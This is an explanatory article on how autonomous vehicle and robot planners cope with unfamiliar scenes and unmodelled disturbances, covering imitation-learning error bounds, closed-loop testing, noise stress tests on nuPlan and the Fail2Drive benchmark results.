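# How autonomous vehicles and robots cope with unfamiliar inputs and unmodelled disturbances

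## What a planner assumes and how the world departs from it

Autonomous vehicles and robots sense their surroundings and move through them without a person at the controls. The software that chooses their path or actions is called the planner. Engineers build the planner before the machine is deployed, and they assume that the streets will resemble those in their recordings, that the car will respond to steering as its mathematical model predicts, and that the camera will work. Sometimes an assumption fails. The machine may encounter an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the inputs engineers trained or designed the system for. It may also encounter a disturbance, which is any influence on its motion that its model leaves out, such as wind, wheel slip or a push.

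### One car in one lane

A car follows a straight lane at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with another car ahead. Its perception software uses measurements from cameras, radar and laser scanners to estimate where the car is and what surrounds it. Prediction software forecasts what the car ahead will do. The planner then plans a trajectory for the next few seconds, and a tracking controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. This cycle repeats several times a second. It is called a closed loop because the machine's actions change what its sensors measure next. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone with the same chain of modules, and a household robot arm in which a single neural network maps observations directly to actions. Both of these systems also operate in a closed loop.

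Control engineers write the motion in one line:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

Here k counts time steps of, say, a tenth of a second each. The state x(k) contains the car's distance along the lane, distance from the lane centre, heading and speed at step k. The command u(k) contains the acceleration and steering. The function f models the car and gives its next state if nothing else interferes. The disturbance w(k) is the difference between the car's actual next state and the one f predicts. If the car points one degree away from the lane direction, f predicts a sideways movement of 2.6 centimetres in one step. If a crosswind makes the actual movement 3.6 centimetres, the sideways entry of w(k) is one centimetre.

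The equation does not limit the size of w(k), so a designer who wants a guarantee has to add that limit as a further assumption. The planner also never has x(k) itself, only an estimate from the sensors, so bad sensor data can lead to a bad command u(k) even when w(k) is zero. In a simulator, researchers can add the disturbance deliberately. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for driving planners, adds random numbers to the acceleration and steering rate that the planner commands. The simulated car then executes a slightly different command, and the error spreads through f into its position and heading.

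### Three kinds of planner

A rule-based planner follows hand-written rules and cost functions. A standard example is PDM-Closed, from the family of planners that won a public competition on the driving benchmark nuPlan. As *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) explains, these planners generate candidate trajectories, score each with a cost function and take the best. Engineers can read such a planner line by line and can often give safety guarantees for it. However, they have to anticipate the situations it will meet, and Canevaro and colleagues note that rare situations require exhaustive tuning.

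Imitation learning trains a planner to copy an expert by adjusting a neural network until its output matches what the expert did in each recorded situation. According to *DriveMLP* (2026), this is the dominant approach in driving because it scales well to large recordings of human drivers. Using it assumes that the machine will stay in situations like those in the recordings.

Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error to maximise a reward. CaRL, a recent example, drives in simulation and earns reward for progress, safety and comfort. It makes mistakes during training, so it also practises recovering from them. The method needs a great deal of computation and a carefully designed reward, and it relies on the simulator resembling the road. PLUTO combines two approaches, passing the output of an imitation-trained network through a layer of traffic rules.

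### Replaying a log and closing the loop

An easy way to test a planner is open-loop testing, which replays a log of a human's drive. The test software gives the planner each recorded scene and measures how far its proposed trajectory is from the one the human took. The car never carries out the proposal, so the next scene comes from the log whatever the planner proposed. In closed-loop testing, a simulator moves the car as the planner commands and computes the next observation from the car's new position.

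*DriveE2E* (2025) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop testing by who moves the other road users and where the vehicle's observations come from. Intermediate forms are possible. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) lists three modes in nuPlan: open loop, closed loop with non-reactive traffic, and closed loop with reactive traffic. Non-reactive traffic repeats its recorded movements even if the test car is in the way.

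The choice of test changes which planner looks best. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used published results for seven planners to compare their distance from the recorded trajectory with their closed-loop driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest trajectory error but the second-worst driving score, 37.72, while Hydra-NeXt had a larger error and the best driving score, 65.89. Seven planners are too few to rule out a relation, but these results make a small trajectory error a poor reason to choose a planner. A newer log-based score, which rates collisions, departures from the road and progress instead of distance from the recorded trajectory, predicted driving scores far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over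 eight planners. It still ranked SafeDrive, a cautious planner, third, while SafeDrive came fifth in closed loop, where the simulator penalises slow driving.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) notes that scoring a plan by how closely it matches a human's logged trajectory cannot capture the feedback between the planner's actions and the evolving scene. A trajectory with a small error on the log can therefore still stall the vehicle, steer it into a conflict with other traffic or end in abrupt braking (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*).

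Closed-loop simulation also has limitations. Most driving logs come from sensors on a car, and when the simulated car leaves the recorded path, it may enter space those sensors could not see. Canevaro and colleagues warn that the simulator treats this space as empty, although somebody may have been standing there. The type of simulated traffic also affects the score. When they replayed the human driver's own trajectories on nuPlan's validation set, the score was 96.39 with traffic that repeated the log and 82.02 with reactive traffic, presumably because the reactive traffic no longer did what the human had been responding to.

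### Five kinds of departure

Semantic shift is a change in what a scene contains or means, such as new places, objects, road layouts or behaviour. Canevaro and colleagues took planners trained on recordings from the United States and Singapore and ran them, without retraining, in simulated German cities with pedestrian areas, parking lots and many more pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated car worked correctly and had accurate positions for everyone around it.

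In state drift, small errors accumulate and gradually move the machine into situations absent from its training data, even on an ordinary street. Recordings of careful drivers rarely show a car half out of its lane and pointing at the kerb, so a planner trained to copy those drivers has few examples to follow when it gets there. In one simulated run with noise on the commands, an imitation-trained planner drifted away from the lane centre over several seconds and then crossed into oncoming traffic.

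Corrupted sensor data gives the planner an inaccurate picture of the world. For example, when a drone's camera shakes, motion blur smears the tree ahead in the image sent to the object detector. The planner may then compute a plan that suits the inaccurate picture but not the actual scene.

The model of the machine can also be wrong, or become wrong. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade until its learned motion model makes dangerously inaccurate predictions. The controller still issues commands suited to the drone when it was new.

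Lastly, a person may act, or an outside service may fail, in a way that the design did not allow for. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, one of the faults was that the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that the company's cars also halted in traffic and caused gridlock during widespread power outages in San Francisco in December 2025.

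Real events often mix these kinds. Heavy rain can flood a road, put drops on a lens and make the tyres slip, all within the same minute. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. For example, recordings from Munich don't help a system compensate for a worn motor.

Engineers also distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise that no amount of data removes, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would reduce. Suppose a car brakes n times from the same speed on the same dry road, and its stopping distance varies around an unknown average with variance σ². If an engineer predicts the next stopping distance from the average of those n trials, the prediction error has variance σ² + σ²/n. The first term is aleatoric and stays the same however many trials are run. The second is epistemic, because it comes from not knowing the true average, and it shrinks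 from a quarter of σ² after four trials to a hundredth after a hundred.

The data have to cover the relevant conditions. An engineer learns nothing about braking on ice from a thousand stops on a dry road. Sinha and colleagues also note that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when test and training data come from the same distribution, because a finite dataset contains few of them.

How much of a disturbance a machine can predict depends on what it can measure and remember. One form of noise in *Shift & Drift* is independent at every step, so past errors contain no information about the next one. Another form drifts with a correlation time of half a second, so after a tenth of a second it still has a correlation of about 0.82 with its earlier value. A controller that tracks its recent errors could therefore predict part of the drifting noise.

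### The operational design domain

Makers declare an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they designed the vehicle to work, and do not have to promise that it copes with everything. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from BSI, the British standards body, takes its definition from J3016, the international vocabulary of driving automation, and mentions limits of geography, time of day and traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

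Guidance in the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* requires developers to show that the vehicle is safe inside its declared operating domain and that it detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold. The vehicle must then hand control to a human driver or reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. A legal text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, uses the term "automated driving system" only for systems that can manage every situation reasonably expected within their domain without further input from the driver.

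In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley reports that the draft global technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe the operating domain's geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. A companion regulation on vehicle approval will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, according to a notification dated 30 July from the United Nations (2026).

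A company can narrow its vehicles' operating domain after launch. In April 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles because their software could slow for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it anyway. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company tightened its weather limits while it worked on additional software safeguards.

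The operational design domain specifies operating conditions in terms people can check, such as rain, road type and time of day, whereas the training distribution consists of whatever the recordings happened to contain. A scene on a dry freeway at noon can therefore be well inside the domain yet appear in no recording.

### When an unfamiliar input matters

Machine-learning researchers usually ask how much accuracy a single model loses on unfamiliar data. Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should instead ask about the competence of the whole robot. A learned model is one component in a feedback loop, so the harm from its errors depends on how the rest of the system handles them and on the robot's state at the time.

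Time also matters in their argument. Test images for a classifier may be independent, but the weather usually stays the same throughout a trip, so errors can come in long runs. A drone that would survive one missed detection may not survive ten in a row. The robot also has some control over what it encounters, since it can fly slowly where it has little data. A runtime monitor, which watches for untrustworthy output, is of little use without a safe action to follow its alarm, because the robot must always do something next.

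That position paper reports no experiment, but a result from Hu and colleagues fits its argument. They left the learned planner VAD unchanged and modified only the layers that refine and execute its trajectories. Over 220 simulated routes, the driving score rose from 42.26 to 55.89 and collision events fell from 117 to 97. The test covered only one planner in one simulator, but it shows how much the outcome can change while the learned component stays the same.

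A novel input can be harmless. If a drone's detector misses a distant bird of a species absent from its training data, a collision is unlikely. Missing a nearby tree is much worse, even if the training data contained many trees. A monitor that reacts only to novelty would flag the bird but not the tree.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a Tesla that encountered a truck carrying traffic lights. The Tesla's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The detections were arguably correct, since the traffic lights were real, though inactive and being transported. Only the combination of truck and traffic lights was unfamiliar. When the researchers simulated such scenes, along with stop signs on billboards, the simulated car stopped in unsafe places, including the middle of intersections and the freeway.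 They had programmed their simple planner to obey every sign it detected, so the experiment shows how such failures can happen but not how often they happen on the road.

The appearance of a scene alone therefore cannot show whether the machine is in trouble. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) judge the scene and the vehicle's action together. A car should drive past a picture of a stop sign without braking, but it should stop for a charged fire hose across the lane, even though the hose can look like flat debris.

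## How small errors accumulate in a moving machine

State drift begins with the small errors that an imitation-trained planner makes even on familiar roads. If an error takes the car to a position less like those in the training data, the next error will probably be larger. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can degrade performance.

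### A bound that grows with the square of time

Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 0 is faultless driving and 1 is, say, being off the road. At each step the imitator takes either the expert's action or a different one. Let ε(t) be the probability that it takes a different one in the state the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of ε(1) to ε(T). A developer can estimate ε from recordings of the expert. Ross and Bagnell's result is that the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the reasoning in a short form:

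1. Until its first wrong action, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state the expert would have reached. The probability that its first wrong action comes at step t is therefore at most ε(t).
2. The error rate on the expert's states gives no information about what the imitator does after that. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 steps.
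3. Multiplying each probability by the cost that can follow, and adding up, gives an extra cost of at most T·ε(1) + (T − 1)·ε(2) + … + 1·ε(T).
4. None of the multipliers is larger than T, so the sum is at most T·[ε(1) + … + ε(T)]. The bracket equals Tε, which gives T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps that a single error can spoil.

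If ε = 0.01 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This adds no information, because 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each cannot total more than 100 anyway. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T. With ε = 0.001, for example, it is 10.

The actual penalty depends on when the errors happen. An imitator with an independent 1 per cent chance of error at every step has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in a hundred steps. If every step from the first error onwards carries a penalty of 1 and earlier steps carry none, the expected total is about 37. An imitator that always errs at the first step, and never in the later states the expert visits, also has an average error rate of 1 per cent, but its total penalty can be 100.

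Ross and Bagnell also constructed a problem in which an imitator's extra loss grows with T². Rajaraman and colleagues point out that ordinary imitation learning can solve that problem perfectly from a single recording of the expert, but they also prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. With N recorded episodes and S possible states, there is always some problem on which the learner's extra loss is proportional to ST²/N, even if the learner can try out its own actions and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. The learner has to guess in states it has never visited, and in these problems a wrong guess can leave it unable to recover for the rest of the episode.

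### When errors die out

Most driving errors, however, can be corrected quickly. A competent driver who finds the car 20 centimetres off centre is back in the middle of the lane a few seconds later. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, account for this recovery in their bound. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the imitator's error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 3 and the numbers above, the bound falls from 100 to 3.

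This result has two requirements that recordings of good driving do not meet. First, the error rate is now measured in the states the imitator itself reaches, so someone has to find out what the expert would do there. The same paper introduced DAgger, a training method that asks the expert for those actions. Second, u has to be small. On a road along a cliff edge, one wrong action can do almost as much harm as failing at every remaining step, and then uTε is no better than T²ε. That is why Rajaraman and colleagues could find problems in which asking the expert does not help.

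Control engineers describe recovery as a property of the loop, without mentioning an expert. Let e(k) be the car's distance from the lane centre at step k, and suppose the planner adds an error of one millimetre at every step:

e(k+1) = a·e(k) + 1 mm

For the same planner error, the car's offset depends on a. If a = 0.9, the loop removes a tenth of the offset at each step, and the offset levels off at 1 centimetre. If a = 1, the loop removes none of it, and the offset reaches 10 centimetres after a hundred steps. If a = 1.05, the loop enlarges the offset by 5 per cent at each step, and it reaches 2.6 metres after a hundred steps, which puts much of the car in the next lane.

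A stable loop here means one that behaves like a = 0.9. If two copies of the machine start in different states or receive slightly different commands, the effect of each difference on their later states shrinks at least as fast as C·ρᵏ, where k is the number of steps since the difference, C is a constant and ρ is below 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that if the loop formed by the imitator and the machine is stable in this sense, the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the imitator's summed error on the expert's states. L is the largest ratio between a change in the imitator's command and the change in state that caused it. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, this factor is 30, however long the drive lasts.

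### Continuous actions

In the T²ε bound, ε is how often the imitator's action differs from the expert's. This measure makes sense for a choice between a few options, such as changing lane or staying. But a steering angle is continuous, and an imitator that outputs 2.01 degrees instead of 2 degrees counts as making an error. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple case in which an imitator can bring its average error down to 1/n with n examples, yet still disagrees with the expert every time. There, ε is 1 and the bound is useless, although the imitator is very accurate. For continuous actions, the analysis has to measure how far apart the two actions are.

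On that measure, error can grow much faster than quadratically in the worst case. Their main theorem concerns machines that are stable both without control and under the expert's control. The imitator must be simple: its command varies smoothly with the current state, ignores earlier states, and contains no randomness except noise that is the same everywhere. A neural network that outputs one steering angle for each state roughly fits this description. The theorem shows that in some such problems, a learner can achieve a small error on the expert's states, but every simple imitator's error in operation is larger by a factor proportional to 1.05ᵀ. For a hundred steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how sharply the imitator's command can vary.

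The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. The recordings include corrections for errors in one direction, where both experts act alike, but none in the other direction. An imitator that copies the recorded corrections must still respond to errors in the unrecorded direction with some gain a. With one choice of the constants in the proof, each step multiplies such an error by |1.5 + a| on one machine and by |a − 0.875| on the other. No value of a makes both numbers smaller than 1. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes both about 1.19, so errors grow on both machines. Both machines would settle by themselves if the imitator did nothing, but then it would not be copying the expert.

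The researchers prove that if the machine is unstable without control, error can instead grow as 2ᵀ for any method that learns only from recordings, including methods that remember the past or choose actions at random. The cost function reaches its maximum within a few dozen steps, even when the initial errors are tiny. However, their construction needs at least 43 state variables for a drive of a hundred steps, compared with four in the simple car model of the previous section. They also note that several strategies can prevent the exponential growth in an unstable system with a single variable.

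These theorems describe the worst case, so they do not show that any particular car or robot behaves this way, but they rule out a general guarantee that a small error on recordings means a small error in operation. In a simulation of the difficult stable problem, performance in operation worsened during training while the error on held-out expert data fell. Purely random commands did better than every trained imitator, because the machine settled by itself unless something systematically pushed it away.

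According to the same paper, simple imitation works if the expert's control is stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to T. Such recordings show how the expert responds to deviations, which is information that the two machines above lacked. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that engineers can obtain this information by adding random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstrations, without having to question the expert later.

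Robot arms often work better when the policy commits to a short sequence of actions, or chunk, and executes it without using new observations. The policy cannot react to its own errors during a chunk, so it cannot amplify them. This helps if the machine is stable without the policy, as an arm usually is when a low-level controller holds it at each commanded position. A car is not stable in this way by itself. If its wheels point slightly to the left and nothing corrects them, it leaves the lane.

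### Noise on acceleration and steering

Canevaro and colleagues ran their noise test on nuPlan's standard validation set of 1,118 scenarios. In nuPlan, a planner outputs a trajectory, which is a list of future positions and headings (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, *Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). A tracking controller turns the trajectory into an acceleration and a steering rate, and a simplified car model with one front and one rear wheel computes the resulting movement. The simulator passes a new trajectory to the tracker at every step, according to *Closing the Loop* (2025). The tracker corrects departures from the trajectory, but if the new trajectory starts from wherever the noise has pushed the car, only the planner can bring the car back to the lane centre.

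The noise n(k) on the acceleration and steering rate follows one of two models, with z(k) standing for a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

Independent noise: n(k) = σ·z(k)

Correlated noise: n(k+1) = n(k) − θ·n(k)·Δt + σ·√Δt·z(k)

The correlated model is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Each value keeps most of the previous one, the term with θ pulls it back towards zero, and the last term adds new random noise. Canevaro and colleagues set θ to 2 per second, which gives the half-second correlation time. They used σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the steering rate in radians per second, together with 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for the acceleration in metres per second squared. Both noise models used the same values.

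The researchers intend the independent noise to represent jitter and the correlated noise to represent slower influences such as crosswinds or misaligned wheels. The correlated noise represents misaligned wheels poorly, because misalignment constantly pulls a car to the same side, whereas this noise averages to zero. The researchers describe both models as standardised stress tests, not replicas of particular hardware faults.

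A scenario's score is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by the results of several safety checks. Karnchanachari and colleagues designed these checks so that leaving the drivable area, for instance, reduces the scenario's score to zero. The average score across scenarios can therefore fall because the driving is slightly worse in many of them or because it fails completely in some.

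The test covered PDM-Closed, CaRL and PLUTO, and two more imitation-trained planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. PlanTF uses a transformer network, while Diffusion Planner generates a trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random one. The table gives scores out of 100 with non-reactive traffic. The scores with noise are means over three random seeds.

| Planner | No noise | Independent, weak | Independent, medium | Independent, strong | Correlated, weak | Correlated, medium | Correlated, strong |
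|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 93.31 | 92.23 | 88.40 | 93.19 | 92.39 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 90.92 | 87.21 | 76.46 | 88.49 | 80.05 | 70.45 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 90.39 | 79.77 | 67.87 | 87.76 | 72.08 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 87.22 | 77.52 | 63.40 | 84.31 | 68.03 | 52.90 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 83.02 | 68.83 | 51.97 | 79.29 | 54.46 | 42.69 |

Without noise, less than ten points separate the best planner from the worst. Under strong correlated noise, the difference is 44 points. PlanTF loses half its score, Diffusion Planner 41 per cent, PLUTO 32 per cent, PDM-Closed 24 per cent and CaRL 7 per cent. The planners rank in the same order in all six noise conditions, and also with reactive traffic. Scores vary somewhat between seeds. Diffusion Planner's have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points under strong noise of either type, but this is much smaller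 than the 34 points by which it trails CaRL under strong correlated noise.

The imitation-trained planners did worst, as the theory predicts, but the experiment does not isolate the reason. Their training had included artificially displaced starting positions, so they had some practice at recovering. PDM-Closed, which does not learn by imitation, still lost 22 points. Canevaro and colleagues think CaRL is robust probably because it practised recovering from its own mistakes. However, CaRL's reward also resembles the nuPlan score, and it was the only planner of its kind in the test. The researchers leave open how much each factor contributed.

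### Is correlated noise harder to handle?

All five planners scored lower under strong correlated noise than under strong independent noise of equal σ. Canevaro and colleagues explain that a planner can partly correct independent errors at the next step, while correlated errors build up into a drift that imitation-trained planners cannot recover from. Before accepting this explanation, one should check whether equal σ means an equally large disturbance.

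Without corrections, noise alone would turn the wheels. The steering angle is the sum of the steering rates, each multiplied by the time step Δt. If the noise in the steering rate is independent from step to step, with standard deviation σ, each step adds (σΔt)² to the variance of the angle. There are t/Δt steps in a time t, so the variance of the angle is σ²Δt·t.

Under correlated noise, each kick of size σ√Δt continues to act in later steps, shrinking by a factor of 1 − θΔt each time. Over its whole life it contributes

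σ√Δt · Δt · [1 + (1 − θΔt) + (1 − θΔt)² + …] = σ√Δt/θ

to the angle. Squaring this and multiplying by the t/Δt kicks gives a variance of (σ/θ)²·t over long times.

nuPlan's closed-loop simulation runs at 10 steps per second, according to *ASSCG* (2026), a study of another driving planner. If the noise test used the same rate, Δt is 0.1 seconds. With σ = 0.3 and θ = 2, the variance is then 0.009t for independent noise and 0.0225t for correlated noise, in square radians. The correlated noise therefore has 2.5 times the long-run effect at the same σ. After ten seconds without correction, the typical steering error would be about 17 degrees with independent noise and 26 degrees with correlated noise. The ratio also depends on the simulator: with a time step half as long it would be 5.

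Over intervals shorter than about half a second, the correlated noise produces the smaller error, because at any given moment it is only about half as large, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 radians per second instead of 0.3. It would therefore disturb a loop that corrects errors very quickly less than the other noise would, while a slow loop would be exposed to its larger long-run effect.

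A fairer comparison is between the table's columns for medium correlated noise (σ = 0.2) and strong independent noise, because their long-run variances are close, at 0.01t and 0.009t. The acceleration noise has the same ratio of variances. All five planners score higher under the correlated noise: 92.39 against 88.40 for CaRL, 80.05 against 76.46 for PDM-Closed, 72.08 against 67.87 for PLUTO, 68.03 against 63.40 for Diffusion Planner and 54.46 against 51.97 for PlanTF. They also all score higher under it with reactive traffic.

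This does not prove that correlated noise is easier. Some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between seeds, and strong independent noise is about three times as large at any moment, so it may lower the planners' comfort scores. Comfort makes up an eighth of the weighted average, enough to explain gaps of this size. But the lower scores at equal σ are no longer evidence that correlation itself makes the planners fail, because the correlated noise was also the larger disturbance in the long run. Setting the correlated noise's σ to 0.19 for the steering rate and 0.95 for the acceleration would match the long-run variance of the strong independent noise. Reporting collisions and departures from the road separately would remove comfort from the comparison.

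## What driving planners do in unfamiliar places and scenes

A planner may score worse in a new place because the place is unfamiliar or because it is harder to drive in, and an easier place can hide the effect of unfamiliarity. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a planner by imitation on simulated streets and roundabouts in Parma, Italy, and tested it on highways and streets absent from its training data. It collided in 2.75 per cent of the unfamiliar episodes and 3.75 per cent of the familiar ones, and it left the road less often in the unfamiliar ones. There were only 100 unfamiliar episodes, all in the team's own simulator. The researchers explain that the highways had fewer junctions and no sharp turns. At highway speed, the car had more trouble staying centred in its lane.

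### A hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) separates unfamiliarity from difficulty by testing planners on pairs of routes. It has 100 pairs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and the routes average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic, but one contains a targeted change, such as a deer crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes. Earlier CARLA benchmarks mostly reused the scenarios on which the planners had trained, so planners could score well by memorising them.

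The researchers ran seven learned planners three times each, without retraining them. Six use cameras. One of the six, TransFuser++, also uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The seventh, PlanT 2.0, gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor perception cannot explain its failures. The table gives the percentage of routes each planner drove successfully.

| Planner | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
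|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |

The researchers report that the relative falls average 22.8 per cent. The average success rate drops by 15 percentage points, from 63 to 48 per cent.

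A planner that already fails on the familiar route can't score much worse on an unfamiliar one, so the researchers based their detailed analysis on the four strongest planners: PlanT 2.0, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD. They scored these planners by the harmonic mean of success rate (SR) and driving score (DS), 2·SR·DS/(SR + DS), which is zero if either is zero.

### From harmless objects to a blocked road

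The scenario classes fall into four categories. The robustness category covers changes the planner should ignore, such as a construction site beside the road, a crowd on the pavement or a picture of a child on a bus stop. The four planners lost about 4 per cent on average in this category. PlanT 2.0 lost the most, 13.7 per cent. It swerved widely around a mailbox that stood on the centre line, outside the car's path.

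In another category, the car must slow down or stop for something that looks unfamiliar. The average loss was 7.2 per cent. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long legs like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. Snow or stickers on stop signs affected only SimLingo, whose stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of scenarios. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line.

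Steering around unfamiliar obstacles was much harder, with an average loss of 33.6 per cent. When the researchers blocked the lane with objects that CARLA's standard scenarios do not use as obstacles, TransFuser++ scored 22.78 and the other three between 11 and 12. The obstacles were large and clearly visible in the camera images and lidar data. In one example, TransFuser++ detected no object where the lidar showed an obvious one.

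The largest loss, 53.6 per cent, came in the category that requires unfamiliar behaviour. In one class, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car should stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 per cent of its score although it had the obstacles' exact positions. TransFuser++ lost 26.7 per cent. In one run, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

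In another class, a wall stands across the road, usually printed with a full-size picture of a road. All four planners' average scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to the road in the picture and identified a car in it. But the picture cannot explain the whole result, because PlanT 2.0 does not use images and lidar measures the wall's surface whatever is printed on it. One wall in five had no road picture, and the planners must have failed there too, because their averages were exactly zero.

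A third class puts a small group of pedestrians in the lane, walking ahead of the car. SimLingo's score fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it collided in 87 per cent of cases. SimLingo uses a language model to describe its driving, and in these scenes it often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist. These false descriptions may have contributed to the collisions or only accompanied them. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared SimLingo with and without its language output on a standard set of 220 CARLA routes. The language output improved driving on 14.5 per cent of the routes, worsened it on 23.6 per cent and had no clear effect on the rest.

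The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar routes is weaker in these three classes than elsewhere. The familiar version of a route with a blocked road, a wall or a group of walking pedestrians is the same road without the obstacle. The fall from 100 to 0 therefore compares driving along an open road with stopping for an obstacle, which is harder as well as unfamiliar. A better match for the picture wall would be an obstacle the planners already stop for. The results for each class also come from few routes, since 100 pairs across 17 classes is about six per class.

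### Shortcut learning and causal confusion

Neural networks often learn the feature that predicts the right answer most easily, even if that feature is not part of the object. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) mentions networks that classify the same object differently when its surroundings change. In CARLA's standard construction sites, cones and a warning sign always accompany the blocked lane. The cones and sign therefore predict a lane change just as reliably as the blockage, so training on these scenes does not teach a planner to rely on the blockage instead.

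Gerstenecker and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the construction site. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, although the large warning sign still stood in the lane and the planner had its exact position. In the mailbox test, PlanT 2.0 swerved when a small object stood where a cone normally would, although nothing blocked the lane. The two results are good evidence that cones trigger its lane changes. Without the warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33.15 to 0, but it had scored only a third of the maximum with the sign in place. SimLingo fell from 75.74 to 56.12.

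A related problem in imitation learning is causal confusion, which *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines as a policy's reliance on features that correlate with the expert's actions but do not cause them. Such a policy has low error on recordings but performs poorly in closed loop. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) identified the problem and proposed a remedy, but validated it only in simplified settings.

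*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common case in which an imitator relies on the expert's previous action. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, and a planner makes ten decisions a second. A planner that always repeats the previous action would agree with the driver in 299 of 300 decisions and be wrong only when the light turns green. In closed loop, however, it would never set off.

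The benchmark includes a similar case at junctions. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the test car's right of way. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often. A human driver would brake for any vehicle crossing their path.

The demonstrations may encourage such errors. Ling and colleagues list PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, as the expert that SimLingo and TransFuser++ imitate. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that PDM-Lite gets the type and parameters of the coming scenario from the simulator and solves some scenarios with rules written specially for them. SimLingo and TransFuser++ do not have this information, so they can only associate the expert's manoeuvre with something they observe, such as a cone or a sign.

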